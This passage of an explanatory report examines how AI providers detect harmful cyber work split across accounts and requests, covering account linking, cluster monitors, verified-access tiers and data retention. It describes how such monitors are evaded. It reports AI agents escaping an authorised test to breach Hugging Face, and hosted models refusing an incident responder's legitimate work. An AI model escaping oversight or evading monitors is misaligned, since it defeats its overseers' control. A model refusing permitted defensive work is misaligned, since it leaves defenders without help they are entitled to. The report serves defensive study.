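An inventory or a buffer is less useful if the provider can't tell which accounts belong to the same user. Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts at least makes things harder for an attacker, because each new account may need another payment method or round of verification, and the switching can itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could borrow from banks' know-your-customer rules. Isak and Dressman, who tested Magnet only on users with a single ID, suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices, login tokens or IP addresses.

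Both evasion and account linking have been reported on a large scale for an unrelated kind of abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. The companies bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

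Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. In some cases, partner companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected the largest of the three campaigns while it was still running. Many of the requests looked harmless on their own, and the pattern became clear only when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

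This is good evidence that a provider can connect accounts belonging to a huge operation, but weaker evidence that it can connect those of someone who wants a few pieces of software. The copying campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account and concentrated on a few abilities, whereas a person with two or three accounts and a dozen different requests would leave far less to compare. The case also shows that a determined organisation can obtain thousands of accounts, even from a provider trying to exclude it.

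Linking can also mistake different people for one user. People in an office or a university may share one IP address, a company may pay for hundreds of employees with one card, and a reseller's account can carry requests from many strangers. If a provider treats such a group as one user, Magnet will add up components that different people obtained for different reasons. For example, five colleagues who each obtained a different one of the capabilities A to E would together complete the category. Broader identifiers catch more divided work but also create more false combinations. Verified identities would reduce both errors but would burden customers.

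### Clusters of similar activity

Clustering lets a provider compare accounts without first working out who is behind them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A model summarises each conversation, and the system turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then groups conversations with similar embeddings, and a model writes a description of each group for staff to examine. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

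Clio helped Anthropic find misuse that wasn't visible in any single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. Another run led to accounts reselling access to Claude. Staff investigated before acting in both cases, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on a cluster alone.

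The system also helped find mistakes by the company's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters that the classifiers flagged often but that a model rated as harmless. These included several groups of ordinary programming questions related to security or networking.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intends, and that it may miss misuse spread over requests to different models. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't suited to finding a single serious case. It excludes trusted customers who have agreements that Anthropic won't retain their data. Like other offline review, it may also detect misuse too late to stop someone from obtaining code.

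Clustering is best at finding many accounts that do the same thing, but the parts of a decomposed program can be quite different. They will end up in the same cluster only if something in the requests or the surrounding material connects them.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue that such connections often survive because the parts of an attack inherit subtle features from its objective. Their system clusters requests as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then embeds the request and its context, and adds it to the most similar existing cluster or starts a new one. Each cluster stores its most suspicious entries, regardless of account. If the current request is suspicious enough, or if moderately suspicious entries from several sessions have accumulated in its cluster,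 a second language model reads the collected evidence and decides whether to block the request.

The system maintains running clusters for speed. Regrouping *N* earlier transcripts for every new request, as repeated use of a Clio-style analysis would require, would take a number of comparisons proportional to *N*². Comparing the request with a summary of each of *M* clusters takes only *M* comparisons. With a million transcripts in 5,000 clusters, that is 5,000 comparisons instead of about a trillion. The second language model reads only a small fraction of requests, so there is almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

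Brown and colleagues divided hacking exercises among agents in separate accounts, which let a weak model complete exercises it couldn't solve alone. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier ones. The researchers then hid the attacks in recorded traffic from coding and web-browsing agents, with 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the cluster monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. At a more sensitive setting, the cluster monitor caught 85% of attacks and blocked something in 4.3% of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor disrupted 9% of them when set to catch as many attacks.

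That is a real improvement, but an attack counts as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, so some of those attacks had already made progress. On one measure of delay, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before detection at the more sensitive setting, compared with 37 under the ordinary monitor. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the cluster monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, at false-positive rates between 2.4% and 3.1%. Misuse in practice is much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues report that the cluster monitor's advantage narrows as the volume of benign traffic grows very large.

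The test rules prohibited all hacking exercises, including ones that students and professionals solve for practice. Brown and colleagues adopted this policy to make the experiment possible but don't recommend it. The monitor therefore had to distinguish disguised security work from ordinary software work. It is harder to distinguish a criminal from an authorised tester who needs the same help, and the results don't show how well clustering would do it.

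Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that it sometimes divided one attack among neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous entries could stay in its memory and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variations of the same attempt in different accounts. Brown and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it doesn't solve distributed misuse. In November 2026, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* reported that the same monitor stops standard iterative attacks but not attackers who adapt to it.

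### Several providers and local models

A provider that knew who owned every account would still see only its own traffic. Suppose the user in the Magnet example obtained A and E from one provider, and B and D from another. Each provider's inventory would contain two of the five capabilities, and neither would trigger an alarm. Isak and Dressman did not test attackers who combine models from different companies, but they expect such attackers to succeed more often than those in their experiments.

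Providers could close part of this gap by sharing information. Anthropic shares technical indicators from the copying campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These indicators help them recognise an operation that somebody has already identified. Companies that wanted to detect a divided project for the first time would have to compare records of what their customers had obtained, including customers nobody suspects, which would intrude much more on privacy.

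If the user makes B and D with an open-weight model on a local machine, no provider sees that work, and the inventory stays at two of five even if the monitor links every session and account. But if the local versions are just as good, the provider's model gives no misuse uplift for those parts. Monitoring is most useful for components that a local model can't yet produce reliably. Restricting the expert list to those components would shorten it and probably reduce the number of honest developers flagged, but experts would have to revise it whenever a better open-weight model appeared.

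## What providers do and what it costs legitimate users

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both automatically blocking suspicious cybersecurity requests, restricting customers whose activity looked dangerous, and giving verified security professionals more freedom. Blocking mostly burdens honest people whose work resembles an attack. Reviewing activity over longer periods can catch more harmful work split across requests, but the provider has to keep records of everyone whose activity it reviews.

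### Blocking and suspension

According to OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, automated safeguards look for signs of suspicious activity in a customer's traffic. When the signs pass a threshold, OpenAI can suspend the customer's access to the model while it investigates. Suspensions seem to last seven days, since customers who need access sooner have to contact support.

A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of the app's users. OpenAI can then suspend an individual user, after warnings and a human review. If the company sends no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole company, so a single attacker or false alarm could cut off thousands of unrelated people.

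The security company NeuralTrust describes OpenAI's real-time checks in more detail, based on the system card for GPT-5.6. One classifier reads the model's internal activations while it writes an answer, and the system can pause the output. Separately, a fast classifier flags cybersecurity and biology content, and a slower model trained on the safety rules determines whether to block the answer. The fast classifier reduces how often the slower model has to run, but it sorts by topic, so a request for code that sends email may not count as cybersecurity and would then never reach the slower model.

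OpenAI also uses account-level evidence in a way that is milder than a ban. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first widely available model at the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An honest user flagged by mistake keeps the account and loses only some help, but may never learn why the model refused and so may not appeal.

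Cycode, a company in Anthropic's verification programme, says Anthropic can lift its blocks on high-risk dual-use work for verified users, but not those on prohibited uses such as writing ransomware.

The companies also share technical traces of attacks they have investigated. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which calls for stronger cyber defences.

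### Verified access

In February 2026, OpenAI began offering fewer restrictions to security professionals who verified their identity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The user might want to fix them or to attack a system, and OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions based on such ambiguous requests have hindered people acting in good faith.

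OpenAI now has two tiers of access under the name Daybreak, and Anthropic has had three since October.

| Provider and tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development and simulated attacks | Individuals and organisations, with separate approval |
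| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations on paid plans |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

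Google also gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a government photo ID from individuals, who may also have to take a live selfie, and a business registration number from organisations. A company's own red team must also name its leader, supply evidence of its work, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements provide far better evidence than the unsupported claims that worked for attackers in the Talos records, but Anthropic still has to rely on the company's word about individual tests. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

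Verified accounts are valuable to thieves, so Anthropic requires organisations in the programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have interrupted the ShinyHunters-linked criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

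Verification does little directly against decomposition, because nobody needs special access to ask for ordinary components. It could help indirectly by moving honest users out of the unverified group. Suppose 1,000 honest testers and 10 attackers make the same pattern of requests, so about 1% of the people who show it are attackers. If 900 of the testers and none of the attackers verify their accounts, attackers make up about 9% of the unverified users who show the pattern. The provider then has more reason to restrict those users, including the 100 remaining honest testers.

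Some of those 100 may have no way to get verified. Anthropic doesn't offer the programme on its free plan, and individuals can get only Defense Access. A small testing firm with no accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers to qualify for Red Team Access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company may turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm, or whose legal environment creates a risk of compelled access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

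### What the published figures measure

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate safeguards around the model, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about persistent refusals.

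Removing the outer safeguards therefore made almost no difference on this test. Sol's training alone stopped nearly everything, so Daybreak Blue is of little use to someone whose job is to develop exploits. The figures don't show how well the training would stop an attacker who divided the same work into benign requests, or how often the safeguards interrupt everyday defensive work, which OpenAI says does happen.

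For its API, OpenAI says only that it expects the checks to affect "a small portion of traffic" and that legitimate security work may occasionally trigger them. The checks could still interrupt a large share of security work. For example, if security work makes up 1% of requests, and the checks interrupt 0.1% of all requests, all of them security work, then one security request in ten is interrupted.

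NeuralTrust reports that the GPT-5.6 system card gives a figure for the monitor's overall recall. That figure depends on which cases count as harmful, so recall measured on openly harmful requests wouldn't apply to harmful tasks split into individually benign requests. Results for one model also may not hold for the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI found its November models less resistant to jailbreaks and responded by adjusting what they refuse. According to OpenAI, Astra had been much more robust than Sol only two months earlier.

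Anthropic says its classifiers may block even approved users from permitted work and that it is trying to reduce these errors. Its programme page gives no error rates. Neither that page nor OpenAI's page on cybersecurity checks reports how many flagged users are legitimate, which is the number a security professional would most want before relying on either service.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

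Reviewing sessions in stages can reduce the false alarms that come with searching for rare misuse. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them malicious, and its monitor flags 95% of the malicious ones.

| Review | Malicious sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 10% false-positive rate | 95 | 99,990 | about 1,050 |
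| One monitor, 0.1% false-positive rate | 95 | about 1,000 | about 11 |
| Two monitors in sequence | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 12 |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 0.1% still leaves the provider with about 1,000 false alarms. If it banned every flagged account, it would ban about 11 honest customers for each attacker, assuming one session per account.

The third row shows a simple form of staged review. A fast monitor with a 10% false-positive rate reads every session and passes on 100,085 of them. A slower monitor reads only those and flags 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the legitimate ones. Together the two monitors have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, lower than either achieves alone, and the slower one reads only a tenth of the traffic. The second stage misses nine or ten of the malicious sessions the first caught.

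Staging also makes human review practical. At ten minutes a session, people would need about 16,700 hours to read everything the fast monitor flagged, but only about 180 hours to read what remains after the second monitor. The provider can reserve its most serious measures for the human review stage. Anthropic's verification programme requires human review of automated flags by default, and OpenAI's practice of warning and reviewing before it suspends an individual user serves a similar purpose.

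The calculation is optimistic in two ways. The honest sessions that reach the second monitor already looked suspicious to the first, so a 1% false-positive rate is harder to achieve on them than on ordinary traffic. The second monitor also can't catch anything the first one missed. If the first monitor judges each request on its own and catches only 40% of decomposed projects, the whole system can catch at most 40%.

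A provider can also wait for repeated flags before it acts on an account. Suppose it acts after three flagged sessions in a month, and an ordinary customer has 100 sessions, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, the customer has about a 0.015% chance of reaching three. For an honest penetration tester with the same number of sessions but a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance is about 88%. Waiting therefore protects ordinary customers well but does little for the tester, whose normal work keeps triggering flags. Knowing who the tester is would help more than collecting flags for another month.

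### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI later said that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had driven the attack. According to Cisco Talos, the models had escaped from an authorised test in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards.

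Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. SecurityBrief UK reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the team's requests, which had to include real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attackers' control systems. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to The Stack, Hugging Face complained that the guardrails couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker. The team then analysed more than 17,000 log entries with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

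Cisco Talos uses the case to illustrate a "safety penalty", its term for the disadvantage to defenders when a hosted model refuses legitimate work. Talos says the refusal delayed Hugging Face's response, while attackers can use models without restrictions. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to consider sending refused requests to an unrestricted local model. Hugging Face, quoted in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), similarly said that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own systems before an incident.

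Hugging Face's experience in one breach can't show how common such refusals are. The contrast between restricted defenders and an unrestricted attacker was also unusually sharp in this case, because the attacking models came from a test with relaxed safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

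The case also shows a weakness in filters that judge content. An incident responder has to submit the most incriminating material in full to get it analyzed, but someone who divides a malicious project into benign requests can leave such material out. A stricter filter would therefore block more of the responder's work and do much less to stop the divided project.

Verified access might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the breach. At the time, Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. Defense Access now includes incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic aims to decide applications within two days, which is slow for a company that already has an intruder in its systems. A consultancy helping a client must also wait about a week for approval to do external work.

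### Privacy and data retention

Account-level review depends on stored data. In the example of a million sessions, a provider that kept every session would store 9,999 legitimate ones for each malicious one. Many companies pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers. An account-level monitor would then lack much of the data it needs.

Anthropic generally requires members of its verification programme to accept data retention so that it can monitor for misuse. In July 2026, it told customers with zero retention that they would need to create a separate workspace with retention turned on to join. It has since made an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic would then hold less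 sensitive material, but its ability to catch misuse would depend on what it could still read.

OpenAI handles zero-retention customers differently. It can block their individual suspicious requests, as well as suspend users or organisations that pass a threshold. With less history available, a provider has to rely more on judging each request by itself, and decomposition gets around that check. Customers who choose more privacy may therefore face more interruptions, while the provider has weaker protection against harmful work split across requests.

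The threshold for zero-retention customers implies that OpenAI keeps some record of suspicious activity even when it doesn't keep the conversations. A capability monitor could work similarly. Magnet's inventory, for example, needs only a yes or no for each capability. This record would reveal much less than a full transcript, but it could still show what kind of product a company is developing. If a customer disputed an alarm, nobody could check the entry against the deleted conversation.

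Security professionals risk more than most customers when a provider retains their sessions, which may contain unpatched flaws, details of a client's network or stolen passwords recovered from an attacker. Running the model locally kept this data inside Hugging Face's own systems, which would have been useful even if the commercial models had completed the work. Verification means the provider also holds identity documents, and it excludes researchers who want to remain anonymous.

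### How long hosted safeguards can delay an attacker

An attacker whose requests are refused can switch to an open-weight model, as one operator in the Talos records did. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much capability an attacker would lose by switching. It gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

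AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

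These estimates depend on which tests are used. Epoch AI found an average gap of only four months in general capability between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

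If the gap stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will match Astra's September 2026 abilities in about March or April 2027. It could take longer, since AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in capability that closed models made in April 2026.

Refusals and price would do little to hold back an attacker who switched models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Running a large model privately, however, requires expensive hardware.

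Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believe it is no longer possible to limit powerful offensive AI to well-meaning users. That may be true in the long run, but a six-month delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws before open-weight models can find them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers.

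The value of the delay therefore depends on how quickly honest defenders get access. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks but says decisions are taking longer because of high demand. A month-long approval would use up about a sixth of a six-month window.

Hosted models can probably no longer keep ordinary software components from attackers by refusing to write them. Open-weight models can write many common functions, so these refusals mainly inconvenience honest programmers. Long projects may be different. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by more on the simulated network than on the short tasks, though AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence. If open-weight models are worse at planning and combining parts than at writing single functions, an attacker has the most to gain from using a hosted agent to combine the parts. To do that, the attacker has to give the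 agent the combined program, which is the best evidence a monitor is likely to get.
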